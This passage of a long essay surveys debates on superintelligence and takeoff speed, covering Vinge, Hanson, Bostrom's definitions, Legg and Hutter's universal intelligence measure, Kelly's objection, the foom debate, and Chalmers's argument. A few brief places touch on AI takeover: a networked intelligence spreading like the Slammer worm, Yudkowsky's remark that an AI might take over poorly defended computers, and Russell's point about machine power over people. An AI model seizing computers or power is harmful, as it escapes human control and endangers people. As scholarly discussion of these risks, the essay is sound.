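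Hanson had also argued that people make the easiest improvements first. He pointed out that computers had made engineers much "smarter", but chips hadn't improved any faster because the design problems had grown harder too. A machine that thinks faster also cuts the cost of some kinds of work only once. The economy then makes one jump, which is no reason to expect it to keep growing faster afterwards.

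Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking for the effect to show. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the doubling time would be perhaps two years. He wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. At that rate, AI would take six years to cross a human range three doublings wide.

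The philosopher Max More objected to the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He granted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily, since one can run the program faster. But a fast mind still has to do experiments, wait for the results and work with slower colleagues. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet managed to raise it, so More questioned why human-level machines would do any better. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that great improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

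Part of the answer to More's question is that researchers can't open up a brain, change one part, run ten thousand copies and keep the best, but they can do something close to that with software every day. This makes software easier to improve, though how much easier is again a matter of degree. Vinge replied that most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it. He referred More to the evolutionary argument on the speed of the transition, and said he hoped it would be slow because that would be much safer.

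On 15 September Vinge ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, starting in networks of many small processors. Despite his reputation as a prophet of the singularity, he ranked second the possibility that it never happens, because people never learn to manage complex software. Gentler routes, such as intelligence amplification, came after that.

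Vinge also reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of continued technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress that we would understand less well than past ones. Neither claim was about speed. Hanson gave up at this point. He concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge had strong opinions about timing but wasn't willing to defend them in detail.

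### Soft and hard takeoffs

Vinge said more about the speed of the transition in his 2005 talk. In a soft takeoff, he said, the transition takes years, and people may still argue afterwards about when it began and ended. He said Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected this. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and comes without obvious warning.

"Only briefly" fits both a two-year stay at the human level and a hundred-hour one. Two years is brief by historical standards but long enough for governments to hold hearings and pass laws, while a hundred hours is just over four days. To cross a range of even three doublings in a hundred hours, AI would have to double its ability every 33 hours, about 400 times as fast as doubling every eighteen months. The other reasons for a short stay can't easily explain such rapid growth, so a hard takeoff needs either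 an explosion or a sudden leap from one discovery.

Vinge found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. It might start as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of a military arms race. He thought bans on research were futile, and hoped that intelligence amplification would let researchers keep up with events, even if it didn't slow events down. He had been writing about amplification since "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a story about a chimpanzee that scientists have raised to human intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the essay, had also warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

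By 2008 Vinge admitted that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought a hundred-hour takeoff terribly unlikely. He defended the idea to Orban with two comparisons. Other animals, he said, must have found even Stone Age hunters unnaturally quick to adapt. And the Slammer worm, a piece of malicious software, had reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world within about twenty minutes, as he remembered it. A superhuman intelligence that arose on a network might likewise spread and grow in an afternoon.

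Slammer is a fair example of how fast software can copy itself, but the worm was the same program at the end of those twenty minutes as at the start. It supports the idea that one human-level system could soon become a million, if there are a million suitable computers to run it, but it is no evidence that the millionth copy would be cleverer than the first. The Stone Age hunters did gain new abilities, but over thousands of years. That was fast compared with evolution, and machines could be equally fast compared with us and still take decades.

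### Futures without a singularity

Vinge never regarded the singularity as certain. In a 2005 talk he called it "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that avoided catastrophe, and he discussed what would happen if it failed to arrive. One possibility was a disaster. The other was that Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will, would beat Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. He stated this second possibility as a rule that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power.

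Under this logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in hardware power adds the same amount to what software can do. A computer a million times as powerful as some starting point would gain only twice as much as one a thousand times as powerful. If hardware power kept doubling every eighteen months, software would improve at a constant rate, and AI might take many decades to cross the human range. Vinge had first proposed the rule in the 1998 exchange, where he stressed that he wasn't claiming it was true and hadn't said how to measure effectiveness.

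He named symptoms to watch for. Large software projects would keep failing, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too poor to support radical new hardware. In the distant future, as in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, civilisation would depend on old programs "thousands of years deep", and archaeologists would dig through them.

In the 1998 exchange, he also gave a test for the opposite outcome. If programmers kept writing large systems as exact, predictable instructions, he would bet on Murphy. If they turned to less predictable methods that were more like biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of being programmed line by line, began to take over AI research in about 2012, fourteen years later.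 His prediction about method was good, and its success is evidence against the future in which software never gets past a certain level of complexity. It doesn't settle how steeply ability rises with computing power, which is what the logarithm was about.

In the 2007 interview with IT World Canada, Vinge said he expected the singularity at any time after 2020. He defined it more strictly than before, as the creation of beings that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". The interviewer asked whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov ten years earlier, was a first glimpse of a new kind of intelligence. Vinge attributed Deep Blue's success mostly to better hardware and described it as better-than-human performance "in a single, limited problem area". He expected other areas to follow.

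## How philosophers and computer scientists defined superintelligence, 1997 to 2017

To check Vinge's "only briefly", we need to know what counts as surpassing people, and Vinge used more than one standard. In 1995 he talked of machines smarter than any human. By 2007 his standard was beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, which could take a machine far longer to meet. From 1997 onwards, philosophers and computer scientists tried to define superintelligence, and their definitions differ so much that a machine could meet one years before it met another.

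### Bostrom's definitions

The most widely used definitions come from Nick Bostrom, who took part in the 1998 exchange with Vinge. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill in dealing with people among those fields, as well as creative work in science. The intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

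Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he didn't count them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

His wording changed over the years. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short essays, he required a machine to beat the best human brains in "every significant" domain. The definition most people now quote comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online discussion of the book, gives it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

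"Greatly" excludes a narrow win. If the best person solves 100 problems in a day and a machine solves 101, the machine is superhuman at those problems but not superintelligent. Bostrom did not say how large the margin must be, which matters for Vinge's remark. If AI doubles its ability every four months, it is twice as able as the best person four months after matching them, but takes more than three years to become a thousand times as able.

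"Virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Without them, a machine that had cured cancer and revolutionized physics would not qualify if a person could still outperform it at one minor skill, such as making puns. "Domains of interest" excludes the countless possible tasks that nobody cares about, but it doesn't specify whose interest counts.

The hardest word to define is "humans", which Bostrom used to mean the best individual in each domain. The best chess player is usually an ordinary cook and a poor chemist, so a machine that equalled the best person in every domain would be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived. Genewein and colleagues think such a machine would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

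Beating all of humanity together is harder still. No single engineer could have designed the Saturn V moon rocket, and a machine somewhat better than the best engineer might not manage it alone either. Bostrom used a separate term, strong superintelligence, for an intellect vastly beyond the combined abilities of present-day humanity. The comparison needs limits, because humanity could in principle solve a problem by building a superintelligence to solve it. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the technology and time that their imaginary human experts may use.

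### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Speed superintelligence*. For example, a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed would do 80,000 hours of work in an eight-hour day, about as much as a person does in a forty-year career. But the outside world would seem very slow to it. A kettle that boils in three minutes would take about three weeks of its time. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter, mentions that such a mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

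A fast but typical mind might not meet Bostrom's own definition. With forty years of thinking time each day, it could learn Japanese in a morning and finish a decent textbook by evening, but it might never find a proof that took a great mathematician a week. A simulation of that mathematician would be more likely to meet the definition, at least in mathematics.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, such as a million copies of a competent engineer who divide up the design of an aircraft and finish it overnight. Adding members or organising them better would improve it. A collective qualifies only if it far outstrips every existing system across many very general domains. Today's scientific community can't qualify because it is one of those existing systems, which is consistent with Bostrom's earlier refusal to count companies and the scientific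 community as superintelligences.

The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It might see at a glance why a theorem is true when no person could follow the reason. More specific examples are hard to give, because any that people could fully understand would probably be poor ones. Vinge's strong superhumanity, which he illustrated with the dog's mind, is much the same idea, and his weak superhumanity is speed superintelligence.

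The three forms suit different jobs. *Superintelligence 5* points out that someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one person would. Bostrom argued that the differences between the forms shrink in the long run, because each form could do the research needed to create the others.

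In the short run, whether Vinge's "only briefly" holds depends heavily on the form of superintelligence. More computers might be enough to turn a human-level program into a speed or collective superintelligence, but quality superintelligence requires someone or something to discover how to build a better mind.

### A scale with no people on it

Bostrom's definitions compare machines with people but don't include a way to measure the intelligence of either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay, calls his treatment of intelligence the biggest problem with the argument of *Superintelligence*. Legg and Hutter had tried to supply a measure seven years before that book, in *Universal Intelligence*. They thought IQ was unsuitable for machines because it ranks a person against a group. Some machines might be orders of magnitude more intelligent than the rest, and the group would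 change with every advance in technology.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess. The same framework can describe a chess match, an exam or a day at the office.

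An agent's universal intelligence is its expected success in every possible environment, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including whatever it rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
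- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the results.

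An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Perfect success in the simpler environment therefore adds as much to the score as perfect success in 1,024 of the more complex ones.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter give a formula with fourth powers that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. Betting on 58 would be foolish, and an agent that habitually made such bets would score badly.

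No computer can calculate the score. Suppose the shortest known description of an environment is 40 bits long. To prove that no shorter one exists, you would have to run all the shorter programs and see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. The score also adds up results from infinitely many environments. Researchers can at best test an agent on a sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical version of this test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

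One can still compare simple agents by reasoning about them. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher. At the top is AIXI, an imaginary agent that weighs every computable environment that fits its experience and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Neither end of the scale depends on a comparison with people.

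But nobody knows where people belong on that scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. "Superintelligent" means far above the human level, so nobody can use the scale to tell when a machine is superintelligent until someone works out how humans score.

The measure ignores computing resources as well as consciousness, so a huge table of ready-made answers would score as well as an elegant program that gave the same answers. It also ignores time, since the environment doesn't change until the agent makes its next move. A speed superintelligence would therefore score higher only if it used the extra thinking to give better answers, not if it just answered sooner.

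Knowledge of our particular world adds very little to a universal intelligence score. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth. Google's self-driving system would be much safer, although AIXI would outperform it in environments unrelated to driving. People worried about superintelligence care mostly about performance in this world, which a universal score does not quite measure.

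The weights are also open to objection. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simplicity also depends on the reference machine. If that machine were designed so that a program of a few bits described chess, chess would carry so much weight that Deep Blue would rise in the ranking.

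Legg and Hutter's measure does not use humans as its scale, but it does require someone to choose a reference machine. In 2007 they expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this is not guaranteed in general and called the measure "entirely subjective". Hutter co-wrote both papers, so this was a retreat by one of the measure's inventors.

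José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published a related but more practical test, the C-test, in 1998. It asks for the next letter in a series and grades each series by its complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has 12, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards and one that skips forwards. The complexity depends on both the length of a program that generates the series and the time the program takes to run. Including the running time makes the complexity computable.

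In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) rebuilt the test with a language model in place of the reference machine. The new test can produce questions of known difficulty that no person or present-day AI can answer. Twelve AI models did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The test needs no human scores, but the language model learned from human writing, so human culture influences which patterns count as simple.

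### Exceeding humans on every metric

The strictest definition drops the word "virtually" and counts an AI as a superintelligence only if it exceeds humans on all metrics of intelligence. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's 2007 standard are both of this kind. The definition is attractive because nobody could dispute the achievement of a machine that met it.

The trouble is that a single weak ability is enough to fail. Below are the scores of an imaginary AI on five abilities, on scales that give the median person 10:

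| Ability | Median person | Best person | All humanity together | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 10 | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Writing software | 10 | 80 | 500 | 700 |
| Diagnosing illness | 10 | 60 | 90 | 200 |
| Negotiating | 10 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Learning a card game from one demonstration | 10 | 30 | 40 | 8 |

To apply the definitions, suppose that "greatly" means at least double and that "virtually all" allows one exception. The last column shows the results if the examiners decide that card games don't test intelligence and remove them from the list.

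| Definition | What it requires here | With card games | Without card games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | At least the median person's score on most abilities | Met | Met |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Double the best person on all but one | Met | Met |
| Strong superintelligence | Double all humanity on all but one | Not met | Not met |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Double the best person on every ability | Not met | Met |
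| Strict definition | Above the best person on every ability | Not met | Met |

With card games on the list, this AI fails the strict definition even against the median person, although it negotiates better than all humanity combined. If card games are removed, the same AI passes even against all humanity.

Bostrom's definition is less fragile, but it also depends on how the abilities are listed. An AI that is ahead on four abilities out of five meets "virtually all" only on a generous reading. If the examiners split each of those four into twenty separate skills, the same AI would be ahead on 80 out of 81, and hardly anyone would object to calling that "virtually all".

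Somebody therefore has to choose the list, and every obvious choice has problems. *Superintelligence Reading Group* observes that if the list consists of the jobs people do, farm machinery might count as having reached the human level long ago, because almost everyone once worked on farms. A list of whatever people currently regard as signs of intelligence would keep changing, as it did when computers made arithmetic and memory look trivial. If people remove each ability once machines master it, the list will always consist of things that machines do badly, and no machine will ever pass.

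No machine could meet the strict definition if we avoided the choice by including every possible task. Leike and Hutter proved that every way of behaving is "Pareto optimal" across all computable environments, meaning that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For example, if a quiz gives marks only for the answers your neighbour would have given, mistakes included, your neighbour gets full marks and the cleverest machine imaginable can at best tie. The words "of interest" in Bostrom's definition exclude such quizzes, which is a good reason to keep those words.

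The strict definition also makes a poor test of Vinge's remark, because an AI meets it only when the last of its abilities passes the best person's. Suppose that the AI in the example passed the best person at mathematics, software, medicine and negotiation by 2030, but at card games only in 2060. By the strict definition it would not be superintelligent until 2060, and a sceptic could say that Vinge had been badly wrong. Yet for nearly all of those thirty years, people would have been living with a machine far better than them at the other four abilities.

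### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence "is not a single dimension" and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He compared the usual picture of intelligence to the old belief in a ladder of evolution, with bacteria at the bottom and people at the top. Biologists gave up that ladder because every living species has an equally long history of survival.

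Kelly challenged anyone to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale by intelligence. There is no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than us at nearly everything else. A pocket calculator excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Kelly expected AI to bring many strange kinds of mind, better than ours in some respects and worse in others.

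Kelly was right that a single number leaves out a lot, and the trouble with the weights in universal intelligence supports him. But "smarter than humans" can be meaningful without one. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-universal agreement that one should discard dominated options, which doesn't require weighing one situation against another. Similarly, a machine that remembered, calculated, planned, wrote and persuaded better than any person would be smarter than people, however one weighed memory against persuasion. This requires only that each ability comes in degrees, and Kelly described each type of thinking as a continuum.

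Kelly also predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". The prediction makes sense only if doing everything better is a meaningful idea, so it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the concept has no meaning. The prediction is the more interesting of the two claims because it could turn out to be true.

He reasoned that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a machine built for that one job. He compared this to physical work, where no single machine can outdo an average person at every task, even after two centuries of industry. But a general machine could be worse than specialised machines at their own jobs and still be better than people, just as the blade on a Swiss army knife cuts worse than a chef's knife but better than fingernails. A computer can also store thousands of specialised programs and run each when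 needed, which is harder to do with physical machines.

Some researchers take Kelly's view further. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish realists, who see intelligence as one capacity found in different amounts, from pluralists, who see it as many capacities with no common measure. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, a method that would fail in a forest full of obstacles. A pluralist would say that ants and people are solving different problems, so their intelligence can't be compared.

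If pluralists are right about every case, dominance fails too, because it requires comparisons within each ability. Their argument is persuasive for ants, but much less so when a doctor and a machine examine the same patient, or a mathematician and a machine attempt the same theorem, because people have given both the same problem and can see who solved it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He noted that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, but he thought Kelly's argument failed even if none did. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, including for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it, and their memory for digits doesn't change that.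 A machine could have the same kind of power over people while remaining worse than them at several things. To say which abilities would give it that power, one has to decide that some matter more than others, and asking whether the machine is better on every dimension can't settle that.

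## The dispute over runaway self-improvement, 2008 to 2021

Between 2008 and 2021, a small group of economists, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether a self-improving machine would far surpass people in days, in years or not at all. They were addressing a gap in Good's 1965 argument. Good had assumed, without saying so, that machines would get better at finding improvements faster than improvements became harder to find.

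### One system or a whole economy

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated runaway self-improvement in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts along with a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Firms use tools to make better tools. A better lathe, for example, cuts better gears, which go into a better lathe. When such a cycle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, a set of tools can improve quickly for a while. UberTool plans to keep its improvements secret and use them only to make further improvements, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.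 He thought that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

Hanson also pointed to a real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and the tools never seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. If AI is like that, a system that develops in isolation will fall behind firms that copy from and trade with each other.

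Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's whole list of factors that let one competitor pull away from the rest, but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse lets an engineer edit documents faster but doesn't change her brain. An AI that discovers a better way to learn could use it to look for the next one. Yudkowsky also expected less sharing among AI projects, which would have different values and compete to be first, whereas Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AIs would build on earlier successes any better than human teams with tools do.

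Engelbart's team is good evidence that working on your own tools isn't enough for a takeoff, but weak evidence about AI, because his tools left nearly all the thinking to people. The rest of the disagreement depends on measurable things, such as how much of AI's progress comes from a few large ideas and how many months rivals need to copy them.

Hanson also expected rapid change. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports his forecast that in an economy run by simulated human brains, world output would double somewhere between every month and every year. AI could pass through the human range quickly in that world too, with thousands of firms taking part. The two men disagreed most about whether a single system would make that advance alone.

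### The return on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a question about a quantity: how much more thinking an AI can do after using some of its thinking to improve its hardware or methods. The AI can then use the additional thinking to make further improvements.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. On 2 December 1942 the team raised k to 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before they shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

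The pile was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late ones, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken 1.4 seconds. The speed of growth therefore depends on the delay in the loop as well as the return. In the same way, an AI that can rewrite its own software this afternoon could improve much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky warned against leaning on the comparison. He pointed out that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, but an AI might look for a way around an obstacle, for example by taking over poorly defended computers.

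He described three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so w units of thinking buy an improvement of only log(w). With 1,024 units and logarithms to base 2, the first improvement is 10. Reinvesting it raises the figure to 10.014, and after that it hardly moves. In this world, millions of copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries have gone.
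- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** A world full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries has grown roughly exponentially for decades. No single AI counts for much beside seven billion people, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).** One AI improves its own software or gets hold of far more hardware, and is then clever enough to find the next improvements before the easy ones run out.

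Yudkowsky held the third view, and cited human evolution as part of his evidence. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder for natural selection. He admitted this was "incredibly oversimplified". He added that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do both, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

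The evolutionary record is evidence against the view that self-improvement would fizzle out, at least up to human-level intelligence. It can't show that gains beyond that level would come as easily, and it concerns natural selection, a process that involves no understanding of what it produces.

Yudkowsky also listed Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as relevant. But no chess program designed its successor, and people did most of the work of designing chips. These records can therefore show the effect of extra computing or research, but not the returns when AI systems improve themselves. He proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which historical facts would refute it. There was little to compare at the time, and he quotes a 2010 review by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Researchers began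 estimating the returns in earnest only about a decade later.

### Chalmers's three premises

In 2010, David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument went wrong. He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

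1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Every line carries the condition that nothing prevents people or machines from using their abilities. A nuclear war might, and so might a ban.

Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers with foresight should manage it sooner.

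The second premise is very nearly Vinge's remark, since going from the average person to beyond the best one means crossing the human range. Chalmers thought "within years" would be reasonable but chose "within decades" to be safe. His argument doesn't need self-improvement. It relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to make more intelligent ones. Having children is not an extendible method because, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain may not be one either, because a more exact copy of an average brain is still an average mind. He expected ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people have found ways to improve almost every program ever written.

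The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that progress in machine learning had not been especially fast or easy, and that a learning algorithm often stops improving at a task however much researchers adjust it. This doesn't refute Chalmers, but it shows how much his argument depends on the word "easily". Researchers may be able to improve a method and still need fifteen years for the next step. The best guide to the speed of further progress would be how fast the method had been improving just before it reached human level, which nobody could know in 2010.

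The third premise, Good's intelligence explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs one 10% more intelligent than itself, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and the thesis only has to hold for that long. But if each gain is only half the size of the last, the process soon stalls, as it could in Good's version. The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. At one generation a year, a hundredfold increase takes about half a century, so Chalmers added the assumption that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

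Chalmers's evidence for proportionality was thin. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so a more intelligent person is not necessarily a better designer. Both points seem right. Chalmers showed that an explosion follows if proportionality holds for long enough, but he left open whether it does.

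Chalmers also restated the argument for people who, like Kevin Kelly, doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. Any other ability that increases with programming ability would then explode too. Chalmers thought this more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

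He granted that the process could fail in several ways. People might already be near the limit of possible intelligence, or not quite clever enough to start the process, or the gains might shrink. Programming ability might grow explosively without much improvement in other abilities. Energy or money might run out. But he thought motivation was the most likely obstacle, since people might refuse to build such machines, or the machines might refuse to build successors. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might get it first.

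Chalmers's paper drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in 2012. One recurring difficulty was explaining what it would mean for intelligence, rather than speed, to explode.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter took up that difficulty in 2012. He accepted most of what Chalmers said and imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world, with ordinary people watching from outside. He argued that what either group notices depends on how the extra computing power is used.

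If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the universe outside seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the minds, they have longer to think between events and make better decisions, up to a point. A doctor who spends a week on a blood test will probably do better than one who spends a minute, but a thousand years of thought won't reveal something the test didn't measure. If the extra power is used to add more minds, the society may invent things faster while each member stays as clever as before. Hutter thought an explosion implausible without extra computing power, even with better algorithms.

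People outside the virtual society would soon lose track of what was happening in it. Efficiently compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it, so a very advanced virtual society might look like noise too. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone inside or outside the society observing it. This is less of a problem for Vinge's "only briefly", because people can still write and grade the tests while a machine is passing through the human range of intelligence.

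Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum, as skill at noughts and crosses does. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no practical computer could calculate it. If a perfect player scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, progress appears to have nearly stopped. If the score is instead 1 divided by the distance from perfection, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter found the first scale more natural, but noted that small differences can still matter, as when a sprinter wins a gold medal by a hundredth of a second.

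AIXI, the imaginary agent at the top of the universal intelligence scale, sets the same kind of maximum for intelligence in general. If people were already close to that maximum, machines could become much faster than us but not much better. Hutter and Chalmers both doubted that we are close. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit. Neither could rule it out, because nobody knows where people fall on that scale.

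### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the whole dispute into one fraction, which Thorstad sets out:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. If a hundred good engineers work on a system, and each further unit takes fifty engineer-years, the system gains two units a year.

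Suppose the system does its own design work, so its effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance doubles as well, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence would in theory become infinite in a finite time.

Bostrom's worked example is of the last kind. He assumes that people alone could double the system's intelligence every 18 months with constant effort, and that the system then starts to contribute, at first as much as the people do and later in proportion to its own intelligence. On these assumptions, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

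His justification was Moore's law. If constant effort doubles ability every 18 months, it adds one unit of ability in the first 18 months, two in the next and four after that, so the effort needed for each unit keeps halving. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects that a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as intelligent.

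The second objection is more serious. An eighteenfold rise is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times in the same period. If research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors, it would have far outpaced the growing difficulty. But the argument lacks evidence that doubling hardware gives anything like a doubling of design ability.

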